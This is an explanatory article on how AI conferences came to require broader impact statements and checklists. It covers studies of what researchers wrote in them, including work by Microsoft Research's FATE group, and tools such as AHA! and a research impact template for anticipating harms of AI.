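# Microsoft Research's FATE group on foreseeing the harms of AI and on research impact statements

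## Why did AI conferences start asking authors about the harm their work could do?

The FATE group at Microsoft Research studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in artificial intelligence (AI), and has members in Montréal and New York. Alexandra Olteanu is a principal researcher in Montréal, where Microsoft Research lists one other member of the team, Su Lin Blodgett. Since 2020, Olteanu and a changing set of co-authors have studied why the people who build AI systems, or write the research papers behind them, so often fail to foresee the harm their work may do, and what would help them foresee more of it. She also works on other subjects. Her Microsoft Research profile page, *Alexandra Olteanu*, lists her main ones today as rigor in AI research and the design of human-like AI systems.

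This strand of work began in 2020, when NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest machine learning conferences, started requiring authors to discuss how their research might affect society. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) responded that a key difficulty in doing so is what the writer Arthur C. Clarke called "failures of imagination", by which he meant picturing the future too narrowly. They apply the phrase to harms that the people responsible did not foresee but that look predictable afterwards.

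A broader impact statement is a passage in a research paper about the good and bad effects the work may have on society. It covers what happens after publication, whereas an ethical considerations statement covers issues the authors faced during the research, such as whether participants had consented. A stakeholder is anyone a system affects, including people who never use it, such as pedestrians near a driverless car. Allocational harm comes from an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, as when a hiring model passes over qualified women. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays people. For example, an image search that shows only men for "doctor" reinforces a stereotype, even if nobody loses a job as a result.

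### The proposal of 2018

In March 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers within the professional society ACM, published a proposal on its blog. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something*. They observed that computer scientists routinely justify papers and grant applications by the good the work will do, but almost never mention the harm it could do. They compared this to a medical literature that described the benefits of treatments and left out the side effects.

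The remedy was for peer reviewers to insist that authors consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Most papers already covered the positive impacts, so in practice authors would have to add the negative ones, with citations, perhaps in a short section near the end. One example in the text is a grant proposal for robots that care for older people at home. The researchers would normally promise cheaper care and less repetitive work. They would now also have to discuss the effect on the jobs of more than a million home health workers in the United States, whose taxes help pay for the research.

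As a lenient first test of what counts as "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. That test is easy to apply, but it only requires authors to acknowledge known harms, which is a much smaller task than foreseeing new ones.

The proposal would penalize authors more for failing to disclose harm than for the harm itself. Reviewers would reject many health and automation papers for misrepresenting their likely effects, and Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, an interview with Hecht for *Nature*, summed up the choice for authors as disclosure or the risk of rejection. A paper could still be published if its authors admitted that it would probably do more harm than good. Hecht and colleagues wanted the community to address such cases outside paper review, by considering a researcher's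 choice of projects in hiring and tenure decisions and by being very critical of grant proposals with a net negative impact.

### What NeurIPS required in 2020

NeurIPS took up the idea two years later. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required all authors to include a "statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" and discussing both good and bad outcomes. It also allowed the organisers to reject a submission on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, for instance if its methods or data reinforced unfair bias or if its primary purpose was harm or injury.

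NeurIPS (2020) explained in its answers to authors' questions that no paper could be rejected solely because of its broader impact section. Authors whose work was very theoretical could simply write that the section did not apply to them. The organisers referred authors to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues for motivation and guidance, but the conference adopted only the proposal's request for disclosure, without the threat of rejection.

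Ethics review could lead to a paper's rejection. Reviewers could flag a paper, and the programme chairs passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers went to the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. NeurIPS received over 9,400 full submissions that year, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), so the advisers saw roughly one paper in 700.

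### The dispute

Objections came within days of the announcement. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto said the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", as reported in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020). Grosse thought social impact should be left to researchers who specialise in it, and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own effects on society. Joe Redmon, who co-created the widely used object detection system YOLO, replied that he had given up computer vision research because he worried about how it was used. Redmon said almost no facial recognition research would get published if people took broader impact seriously. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute, called leaving the question to specialists "a misunderstanding of your responsibility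 as a researcher". Raji argued that companies turn AI papers into products so fast that authors have to think about use themselves.

Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that norms for the statements were not yet well established and would take shape over several conferences. He also said the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect anonymous review. But the later guidance was for authors to include them in the version that reviewers read.

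A second, angrier debate followed in December, when the conference met. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, asked on Twitter how NeurIPS would guard against ideological bias in ethics reviews, and since when scientific conferences policed the ethics of technical papers. GeekWire covered the exchange. Rumman Chowdhury, formerly head of responsible AI at Accenture, answered that qualitative methods have their own rigor and that ethical assessment can be generalisable. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI said that considering the ethical impact of research was "absolutely essential", but that Domingos had a point about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas. In a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Jack Poulson, the founder of an industry watchdog, saw value "even in getting people to think about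 these things".

Domingos made the longer case in The Spectator Australia's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on the social goods and evils of an obscure technical advance. He also argued that machine learning algorithms are mathematical formulas and can no more be racist than the equation of a straight line. The first complaint is weakened by the fact that authors of such papers could opt out in a sentence. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) found that about 10% of accepted papers did. The comparison with a straight line leaves out the data that a trained model depends on, which Domingos granted in the same article can be biased. The worry about ideological reviewers is more serious because the call for papers did not define "unfair bias",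 though four rejections are too few to show a pattern either way.

Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) also organised a workshop at the conference, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, on 12 December. Hecht sat on a panel there about ethical oversight in peer review. Partnership on AI, a co-host, counted 15 accepted papers, including the one by Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford.

### The objections and the replies to them

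Prunkl and colleagues, a group based mostly at Oxford, gave the fullest account of what such a rule might achieve and how it might go wrong. They expected it to help foresee the effects of research, since authors know the technical limits of their own methods, and to give policymakers earlier warning. They also hoped that researchers would get used to reflecting on consequences, and that the statements would show where the field agrees about risks. They based all of this on analogies with ethics boards and funding bodies, because nobody had yet studied the final statements in depth.

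The first difficulty on their list is that the effects of research are hard to predict. One machine learning technique may have many applications, and even social scientists who specialise in forecasting effects find it hard. This is an example of what David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when its effects are hardest to foresee, and by the time they are clear, firms and users have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Researchers write impact statements early in a technology's development, when its effects are still hard to foresee. Prunkl and colleagues point out that the research itself is already finished by then, whereas an ethics board or a funder can step in before it starts.

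Hecht and colleagues answered the objection that harms are uncertain by arguing that authors already make predictions whenever they promise benefits, so the field already lives with the problems of guesswork. Many harms were also easy to guess. It was obvious for years, for example, that driverless vehicles could disrupt employment. This argument is more convincing for applied research than for a new optimisation method, where the promised benefits are usually as vague as the harms.

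There was also no agreed good practice. The nearest thing to evidence comes from outside computing, in an experiment described by Prunkl and colleagues. A British research council required nanoscience applicants to submit a register of risks, including environmental and societal ones. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal impacts; most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they felt "out of their depth" because they lacked guidance. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Prunkl and colleagues therefore recommended guidelines, training and example statements, but warned that overly prescriptive guidance leads to boilerplate.

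Hecht and colleagues expected boilerplate statements but accepted them because papers at the time almost never considered negative effects. Prunkl and colleagues were more concerned that a shallow statement can give readers a false sense of security and teach authors to treat ethics as a box to tick at the end. Which side is right depends on what the shallow statement replaces. Little is lost if authors would otherwise have said nothing, but a good deal is lost if they would have done a careful study with people who know the affected community.

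Authors close to a deadline will work on the paper before the statement, especially if the statement hardly affects acceptance. Prunkl and colleagues proposed prizes, encouragement to cite good statements, and a real role for statements in peer review, though they conceded that reviewers were already overstretched.

Neither text has a good answer to social pressure. Employers may want researchers to play down risks for commercial or legal reasons, and nearly two in five of the papers accepted in 2020 had at least one author from industry, according to Ashurst, Hine and colleagues. Prunkl and colleagues could only say that the community needed to address the fear of legal or political backlash. Cognitive bias is a similar problem, because motivated reasoning leads people to overlook or belittle the risks of their own projects. Outside experts can correct for some of that at the review stage,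 but an author writing the section alone still has to think of the harm in the first place. Boyarskaya and colleagues set out to address this problem.

### The rules since 2021

The separate section lasted one year at NeurIPS. Beygelzimer and colleagues, the programme chairs for 2021, concluded from authors' feedback that they wanted more guidance and flexibility. The chairs replaced the section with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Authors now had to say whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, and could do so anywhere in the paper. The discussion counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Authors could answer "no", and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about harms instead of punishing it. Ethics review stayed, with published criteria. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*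 (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) gave guidance to authors and reviewers. Its co-authors included Kate Crawford, who also co-wrote the paper on failures of imagination.

That arrangement is still in force. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist in the handbook for its 2026 conference. Authors need not include a section titled "broader impacts", but they should still consider negative effects. According to a copy of the conference's checklist guidelines that circulates online, NeurIPS will reject papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. Answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject. Ethics reviewers can only comment, but the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds "in extreme cases".

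ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, still requires a separate impact statement, which NeurIPS has dropped. ICML's 2026 requirement uses nearly the same words as NeurIPS's in 2020, and the statement does not count towards the page limit. If a paper's consequences are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, authors may copy a stock text that mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and reminds them that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. Here too, the programme chairs can reject papers on ethical grounds. Position papers, which argue for a view, need no impact statement at ICML.

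By 2021, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ACL (the main meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) had also set ethical expectations and introduced ethics reviews (NeurIPS, 2021). In its author guides over the following years, ICLR encouraged a short ethics statement but did not require one.

The ACL conferences share a submission system, ACL Rolling Review, and a checklist that its organisers based largely on the NeurIPS one. Authors fill in this *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, and the organisers also expect them to discuss societal impacts and limitations in the paper itself. The answers used to stay inside the review process, but since the EMNLP 2025 conference, the ACL conferences have published them with each accepted paper, so any reader can compare them with the work. ACL Rolling Review announced the change in *EMNLP 2025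 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

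## What did researchers write when asked to foresee harm, and what did they miss?

Under the 2020 rule, each of the nearly 1,900 accepted NeurIPS papers included a broader impact statement, so anyone could read what researchers wrote when they had to think about harm. Boyarskaya and colleagues were among the first to study the statements, before the conference had met. Their workshop paper is short and draws on few statements, but three larger studies have since measured some of the habits it describes.

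### Two ways to get the future wrong

Besides failures of imagination, Clarke described failures of nerve, which Boyarskaya and colleagues summarise as an inability to imagine entirely new discoveries and technologies. To use an example that isn't theirs, someone who thought in 1890 that the motor car would never work showed a failure of nerve, while someone who foresaw the car but not traffic jams showed a failure of imagination.

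They worry less about failure of nerve in AI, because a run of advances has accustomed researchers and users to thinking that AI could help with almost any problem. They consider failures of imagination more serious than before, because research now quickly becomes products that affect many parts of life. They also doubt that checklists would help. Even well-researched checklists tend to be general, so they miss differences between technologies and between the people affected, and they may narrow what their users think about.

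The paper conjectures that failures of imagination often explain why researchers do not anticipate harm. An author who sees a harm but leaves it out, for fear of reviewers or an employer, may write the same statement as an author who never thought of it, so reading the statements is not enough to tell the two apart.

### What the first 35 statements contained

Boyarskaya and colleagues read the impact statements in 35 accepted papers that were already online as preprints and grouped what they found into themes, six of which worried them.

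Many authors neglected stakeholders, typically minority groups. They took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harm" to mean obstacles to deployment, or something that happens only in war or a mass disaster. If they considered bad intentions at all, they attributed them to users, never to developers. Some also passed responsibility on to others, such as engineers who might misuse an algorithm. Other authors confused technical progress with social benefit and treated the statement as a sales pitch. In one paper, the stated impact was that the method might be used in robotics, a growing field that could revolutionise technology.

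Some authors let their topic limit what they considered. Those who wrote theory papers suggested that they were exempt, and those who wrote fairness papers did not mention that their own methods could have bad effects. Others stressed the net impact, weighing possible harms against unrelated benefits. The last worrying theme was overconfidence. One team conceded that their method might fail and confuse engineers, but were sure that this "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

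Four themes were encouraging. Some authors considered a variety of stakeholders. Some admitted that they could not foresee everything or recommended working with experts in the field where the research would be applied. Others discussed the risks of the remedies, such as relying too much on automated methods, or gave concrete examples of harm, such as the effect on people paid to label data on crowdsourcing sites.

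Quotations from a paper by Hu and colleagues illustrate two of the worrying themes and one of the encouraging ones. Hu and colleagues blamed harm on users' motives, but they also discussed the effects on researchers, engineers and society in turn. Because one paper can contain both kinds of passage, the themes don't divide authors into careful and careless ones.

### A way of thinking about harm

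Boyarskaya and colleagues consider the usual division of harms into allocational and representational too narrow. It leaves out, for example, anxiety, physical injury and the loss of autonomy when a system nudges people towards certain beliefs. They propose that authors instead work through three sets of questions.

The first set concerns who is affected. A system can affect its users and developers, but also people it rates, such as an academic on Rate My Professors, and people whose work it distributes, such as a musician on Spotify. It matters especially how vulnerable people are to the system's effects and how much control they have over it.

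The system's affordances, meaning what it lets people do, come next. A search engine and a specialised prediction program create different risks because people interact with them differently. A system that restricts access to a critical service directly hurts the people it shuts out. One that decides whose work gets seen affects both the people who make the work and those who look for it.

In the remaining questions, an author asks what may be harmed (well-being, opportunities or dignity, for instance), how (at once or repeatedly, through an action or a change in beliefs), and why (because of a wrong result or the process that led to it).

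Boyarskaya and colleagues mention a good test case in passing. Developers built programs called sentiment classifiers to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. The paper does not apply its questions to this case, so the analysis below is only an illustration.

Product reviews mainly affect shoppers, sellers and the retailer, and a seller can usually see the reviews and dispute them. Suicide prediction affects people in distress, who are much more vulnerable. They also have much less control, because they may not know that a program reads their messages and have no way to correct it.

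The affordances change too. A retailer averages thousands of scores, so one misread review hardly matters. A crisis service may act on a single score by sending someone to a person's home, or do nothing because the score was low. Someone may die if the service misses a warning, and a false alarm can bring an unwanted visit from the police. Errors may also be more common for some groups, such as teenagers whose slang rarely appears in product reviews. Scanning messages can do harm even when the results are right, since people who learn about it may stop writing honestly to friends.

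These harms are fairly easy to list once somebody has thought of the second use. Thinking of that use is harder, and the questions help less with it. An author who asks what the system lets people do might notice that it can score any text, not just reviews, but would still have to think of suicide prevention. Boyarskaya and colleagues also advise consulting affected people and experts such as social workers throughout a project, which seems more likely to bring up a use the developers had not considered.

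They also discuss what authors can do when they cannot foresee every use. Authors can permit only the uses they consider safe. This at least acknowledges the limits of their foresight, but the permitted uses may not serve everyone's needs. Authors can instead forbid particular uses, but that only works for dangers they have already thought of.

### Two remarks about theory

The evidence for all this is thin. The sample was 35 papers that were online early, under 2% of those NeurIPS accepted, and some authors may have improved their statements before final publication. Boyarskaya and colleagues do not count how many statements contain each theme, so a habit could have occurred in two statements or thirty. They also do not explain how they sorted the passages. They did not test their framework for the paper, and they offered it to start a discussion, not as a definitive method.

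Boyarskaya and colleagues classify two quotations differently even though they are almost the same. Vialard and colleagues called their work "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". Boyarskaya and colleagues list this among the worrying examples, as a case of theorists claiming exemption. Pfau and colleagues called theirs "primarily theoretical, making its broader impact difficult to ascertain", which Boyarskaya and colleagues list among the encouraging examples because it admits uncertainty.

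Vialard and colleagues conclude that the impact is probably slight for now, whereas Pfau and colleagues comment only on their own knowledge and leave the question open. But Vialard and colleagues also hedge, with "likely" and "current", and readers can't learn from either remark who might get hurt. Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that acknowledging uncertainty can be a pitfall. A better test would be whether the authors go on to name a possible consequence.

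### What the larger studies found

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos labelled a random sample of 300 of the final 2020 statements by theme, stopping when further statements added little. Ashurst and colleagues covered all 1,898, mostly by counting words. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, including Su Lin Blodgett of the FATE group, labelled a random sample of 231 statements from 2021 papers, when authors no longer had to include a section.

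| Habit described in 2020 | Nanayakkara and colleagues (300 statements, 2020) | Ashurst and colleagues (1,898 statements, 2020) | Liu and colleagues (231 statements, 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating theory as exempt | 9% saw no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because the work was theoretical | 25% of theory papers opted out, against 10% overall | 8% wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact |
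| Stressing benefits | Common, but no count | 4.6 positive words per statement, 3.6 negative ones | 36% focused on benefits, mostly alongside harms |
| Overlooking people affected | 64% mentioned someone, or at least a field such as healthcare | No data | No count |
| Leaving action to others | 24% indicated who should act; 7% recommended action without saying by whom | No data | 11% proposed a way to reduce harm; 2% had carried one out |

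All three studies found that some theorists considered themselves exempt, but they were a minority. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that another 10% of authors called their work theoretical but discussed possible consequences anyway. Ashurst and colleagues found statements in three-quarters of theory papers, even though the authors could have opted out. That figure is generous, because they counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, whatever it contained.

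The preference for good news is also well supported, though the gap between positive and negative wording is modest. Ashurst and colleagues call their word count a crude proxy, since an author who mentions healthcare probably means a benefit without using a positive word. Four in five statements contained at least one negative word, but such a statement can still say little about harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors described benefits at length and then added one caveat, such as that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Efficiency was the most frequent impact in their sample, at 30%, ahead of bias at 24% and privacy at 19%. Authors often did not explain who would gain from greater efficiency, which supports the complaint that they confused technical progress with social benefit. Only 6% discussed effects on work and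 employment.

The claim about neglected stakeholders remains unresolved. Some authors in the larger sample mentioned specific groups, such as people with aphasia or artists who might lose work. However, the 64% also includes vague references to a field and combines people who might benefit with people who might suffer, so it cannot show whether authors overlooked minority groups.

Liu and colleagues found that authors warned of malicious users in 14% of statements, and of harm outside the settings for which they had designed their work in 18%. Many left it to practitioners to take care, without saying how, or argued that their paper only shared the problems of its whole subfield. They named a narrow range of dangers, and fake news and surveillance were among the most common. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors also consider what well-intentioned people might do with their work. The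 suicide classifier, for example, could do harm even if everyone involved meant well.

Researchers may have missed harms as much from lack of effort as from lack of imagination. The median statement in 2020 had 138 words, although the statement in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had 4,337. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help. When the separate section became optional in 2021, the share of papers with any discussion of societal impact fell to 33%, according to Liu and colleagues, who searched for phrases such as "negative impact". Discussions in the main text had a median of 113 words, only slightly shorter than before.

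### Statements since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a newer count on this scale. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) still cites studies from 2021, including the one by Nanayakkara and colleagues, as evidence that authors emphasise benefits and avoid discussing risks. In a narrower field, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that authors underused ethics statements and often failed to engage with the ethics of their work.

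Individual papers show that researchers still use the old arguments, though not how common they are. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) repeats the argument from the subfield. It answers the NeurIPS checklist's question on societal impact with "N/A", on the grounds that the work is foundational and adds no risks to those of the underlying models. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also answers "N/A", which under the checklist's guidelines means that the work has no societal impact, but then explains that the paper discusses benefits and not harms.

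Those guidelines, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reproduces, give disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of malicious or unintended use. These examples closely resemble the short list Liu and colleagues found in 2021, when the checklist already came with examples. The resemblance is consistent with the worry that checklists narrow the range of harms researchers imagine, but it doesn't prove it, because researchers were already writing about fake news and surveillance in 2020, before NeurIPS had a checklist.

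No one appears to have counted how many authors use ICML's stock text, either. The impact statement in *Tool-Genesis* (2026) consists of ICML's instructions to authors, with the stock text still in quotation marks. Its authors apparently forgot to replace the template. This is only one case, but it shows how little attention authors can give a compulsory section.

### When a reviewer objects

An ethics reviewer can point out a harm that the authors missed. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which concerned 50 papers. About 70% raised questions of ethical judgement, such as discrimination or surveillance, and 22% concerned rules, such as missing documentation of ethics approval. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding something to the paper, and 6% recommended removing something. Reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem about twice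 as often as they asked them to reduce it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. The sample excludes 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are not public.

Authors can easily say they will make changes while a decision is pending. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened afterwards at ICLR, which also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. It found 446 later versions of papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that were then rejected or withdrawn. In 217, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they described or discussed it. Only 76, or 17%, showed a change in the research itself or its procedures, such as new safety evaluations, consent from participants or the removal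 of identifying details.

Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full, and found that authors often conceded points to reviewers but did not include those concessions in the next version. Their figures probably understate the effect of the flags, because they could not follow authors who gave up a project in response. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case leaving the research alone was reasonable. They interviewed only three authors, too few to say much about motives. Still, most of the authors they traced had been told of a specific concern and did not change the research, which a failure to imagine harm cannot explain. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper.

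### A proposal to start from other people's criticism

Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote both the 2021 and the 2022 study, thought many of the impact statements were fairly vacuous. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on the Statistical Modeling blog, she suggested that authors instead discuss societal impact in the related work section, where they already compare their paper with earlier research, and cite critical studies of similar technology. They would add their own thoughts only where they saw a gap.

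Hullman's reasons were mostly practical. Authors have little incentive to be frank about their own work, and critics are under less pressure to say the minimum. Few machine learning researchers have trained in social questions, but they know how to review literature and how reviewers respond when a relevant citation is missing. Authors also tend to write the related work section early, when they might still adjust the project, though Hullman was less confident that many would. Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on harm before deployment. Hullman agreed that authors know the details best, but thought it contradictory to call the consequences hard to foresee and then expect people who had never considered them to describe them well.

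A commenter on the post objected that authors would rush to cite any critical paper they could find, whatever its quality, and would copy one another's citations for years. The commenter added that very new research might have nothing to cite. Hullman replied that she did not advocate the statements and only wanted a better version if they were going to stay. Researchers with low-risk papers could still opt out.

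The point about new research is more serious for anybody worried about failures of imagination. Citing critics helps authors find harms that somebody has already described, as does Hecht and colleagues' suggestion of starting with harms in the news. Citing critics would probably improve a statement written in an hour, but it would help less in anticipating a use that nobody has thought of yet. The commenter also proposed letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and comparing the two groups' effects a year later. Hullman told another reader that an experiment could test whether authors find her version easier and write better statements with it.

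## Can tools and templates help people foresee more harms?

Hullman proposes that authors start from harms that critics have already described. Other researchers have tried to help people think of harms themselves, using forms with questions to answer or software that suggests examples. People who tried these aids usually listed more harms, or noticed some they thought they would have missed. It is much less clear whether the extra harms are the important ones.

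### How AHA! works

*AHA!* (Anticipating Harms of AI), by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues including Olteanu (2023), presents a tool for listing possible harms before anyone builds or launches a system. Its opening example is the algorithm that the British government used to predict exam grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel the exams. About 40% of students got lower grades than expected, and the government withdrew the grades after protests. To foresee this, someone would have had to consider students, families, universities and officials, as well as several kinds of error, all at once.

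AHA! organises these combinations in an ethical matrix, a table that researchers first used to think through the effects of biotechnology on food. The user begins by describing the planned system in a sentence or two. In one test scenario, a tech company wants AI to scan résumés and predict which applicants suit a job. Each row is a stakeholder, such as the applicant, the hiring manager or the applicant's family. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 proposes stakeholders, and the user edits the list. Each column is a way the system might go wrong.

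For every cell, AHA! generates a vignette, a short unfinished story that begins "imagine you are" and names the stakeholder. GPT-3 and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, then finish the story. Finally, people sort the endings into types of harm.

One cell covers a false negative, in which the system rejects a qualified applicant. (Recommending an unqualified one would be a false positive.) The vignette puts the reader in the applicant's place, explains the mistake, and breaks off at "you may be harmed because". One person might write that they lost a better salary, which would count as a lost opportunity, an allocational harm. Another might write that they began to doubt their abilities, which would count as self-doubt, a harm to well-being. Other rows show how the same mistake affects other people. The company misses a good employee, and one ending for family and friends described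 frustration at seeing a loved one treated unjustly.

The story addresses the reader as "you" because crowd workers seemed to engage more deeply that way in early trials. The team also learned to state what happens after the system makes its prediction. When the story left this open, the crowd workers and GPT-3 wrote about problematic uses of the system instead of the harm that followed. Specifying the use made the endings more relevant, but AHA! then takes that use as given. A developer who described a program for sorting product reviews would not learn from AHA! that somebody might later use the program to predict suicide.

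### What the tests of AHA! found

Buçinca and colleagues tried the tool on five imaginary systems based on real incidents. One handled hiring, and the others judged loan applications, removed toxic posts from social media, scanned employees' emails for toxic language, and diagnosed a disease from medical records. The team collected 4,113 examples of harm from GPT-3 and 98 trusted crowd workers. Two of the researchers judged 7% of the examples not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense. That figure somewhat understates how often crowd workers gave poor answers, because the team had already flagged about 40% of the responses to each task as spam or careless work and asked for new ones.

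The columns combined four two-way choices, giving 16 kinds of faulty behaviour. The error could be a false positive or a false negative, could happen once or repeatedly, and could be egregious or of unstated severity. The vignette could name a harm, such as financial strain, or leave it open. Naming a harm produced more examples of that harm or related ones. In most scenarios, the endings described different harms for false positives than for false negatives. For example, they contained more representational harm when the system missed toxic posts, and more allocational harm when it wrongly flagged posts.

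Whether errors were one-off or repeated made no significant difference, and neither did their severity. The wording may explain this. In the social media scenario, the only change for repeated errors was from "a post" to "posts", which a hurried crowd worker could easily overlook.

The team also counted how many distinct types of harm each source produced for the average stakeholder.

| Scenario | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together | Gain over the better single source | Did false positives and false negatives bring out different harms? |
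|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 11.09 | 10.91 | 13.58 | 22% | Yes |
| Loan applications | 9.00 | 10.27 | 13.72 | 34% | No |
| Social media posts | 13.92 | 12.92 | 18.46 | 33% | Yes |
| Employees' emails | 13.67 | 14.08 | 19.17 | 36% | Yes |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.23 | 7.65 | 11.00 | 34% | Marginally |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that combining people and a model gives a more diverse list than either alone. But each cell had three endings from the crowd and three from GPT-3, so the combined pool was about twice as large, and they do not correct for that. A fair test would have compared pools of equal size, since six endings from the crowd alone would probably also have contained more types than three.

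Some evidence suggests that the mixture itself helps. Overall, GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being, while the crowd wrote more about stereotypes, reputations and legal trouble. This difference was only marginally significant in hiring, where combining the two helped least.

Buçinca and colleagues also did not compare the lists with harms that later occurred, or report whether the lists included what had gone wrong in the incidents behind the scenarios. Comparing the lists with actual harms matters most, because a long and varied list can still omit the harm that eventually happens.

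### Three disputes about using it

The team then interviewed nine people with expertise in responsible AI, seven from one large technology company and two from universities. Each brainstormed harms for a scenario before looking through AHA!'s examples. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One said they should have thought of content moderators, whose work they knew to be stressful. Others considered some examples out of scope, such as distress that comes with any job application. Developers without training in responsible AI might have missed more, but the team did not interview any.

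The interviewees disagreed about whether AHA! would replace thinking. Some wanted to give it to product teams at the start, because teams without training in responsible AI struggle to begin. Others feared that teams would copy its examples into their impact assessments and never learn to foresee harms themselves. Buçinca and colleagues mostly agreed with the second group. They recommended AHA! mainly as a check after a team has done its own thinking, though they also saw a use for it when people do not know where to start. They advised against using it alone to fill out an assessment.

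A policy specialist worried that AHA! can generate so many harms that the work shifts from thinking of them to finding the ones a team can act on. Another interviewee thought a long list could be useful, because hundreds of legal issues might persuade executives to pay for a legal team. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that crowd workers could rate severity, but urged caution about automating a decision that depends so much on values.

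Several interviewees wanted the tool to suggest remedies, and one asked, "What do I do with this information?" Buçinca and colleagues argued for keeping the search for harms separate from the search for remedies. Research on brainstorming favours collecting many ideas before narrowing them down, and a team that starts on solutions early may fixate on the first problem it can solve. Choosing a remedy also takes technical, legal and organisational knowledge that a general tool is unlikely to have. One interviewee who reviewed impact assessments agreed, because product teams tended to describe a harm and its solution together. The argument for listing harms first is good, but it does not help a team that then lacks the time, budget or authority to act on them.

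Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), of the University of Amsterdam, wanted to build on AHA! but found that neither its code nor details of its prompts were available. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* describes their reconstruction, which uses GPT-3.5 and no crowd workers, and they published its code and prompts. Even with the original code and prompts, they couldn't have repeated AHA! exactly, because OpenAI had by then withdrawn the version of GPT-3 it used.

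The new tool produced meaningful harms in 93.7% of the cells where the vignette had not failed, close to the original's 93%. The vignette failed in 9% of cells, so the figure across all cells is about 85%. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that whether an error was one-off or repeated made no difference, but false positives and false negatives differed significantly only for social media posts. They also had the model rate how severe and how likely each harm was, and its ratings were "high" in almost every case. That supports the original team's caution, at least for a model of that generation.

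### A template for researchers in companies

AHA! is for people planning a product. Microsoft already required its product teams to complete an impact assessment before launching AI features, but such forms are usually designed for a system with a clear use, which a research paper may not have. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025), Wesley Deng of Carnegie Mellon University, with Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of the FATE group, designed an impact assessment form for research.

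In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies and found four factors that influence whether people consider the harm their research may do.

Relationships with product teams were one factor. Many researchers believed their work affected society only through products. But they often did not know whether a product team would use their work, or had no say in how, so they left responsibility for harm to that team.

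Company culture was another obstacle because it rewarded speed and good news. A junior researcher had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but kept quiet so as not to be "a buzz killer" in front of an excited manager. A brainstorming tool would not have helped, because the researcher had already thought of the harm.

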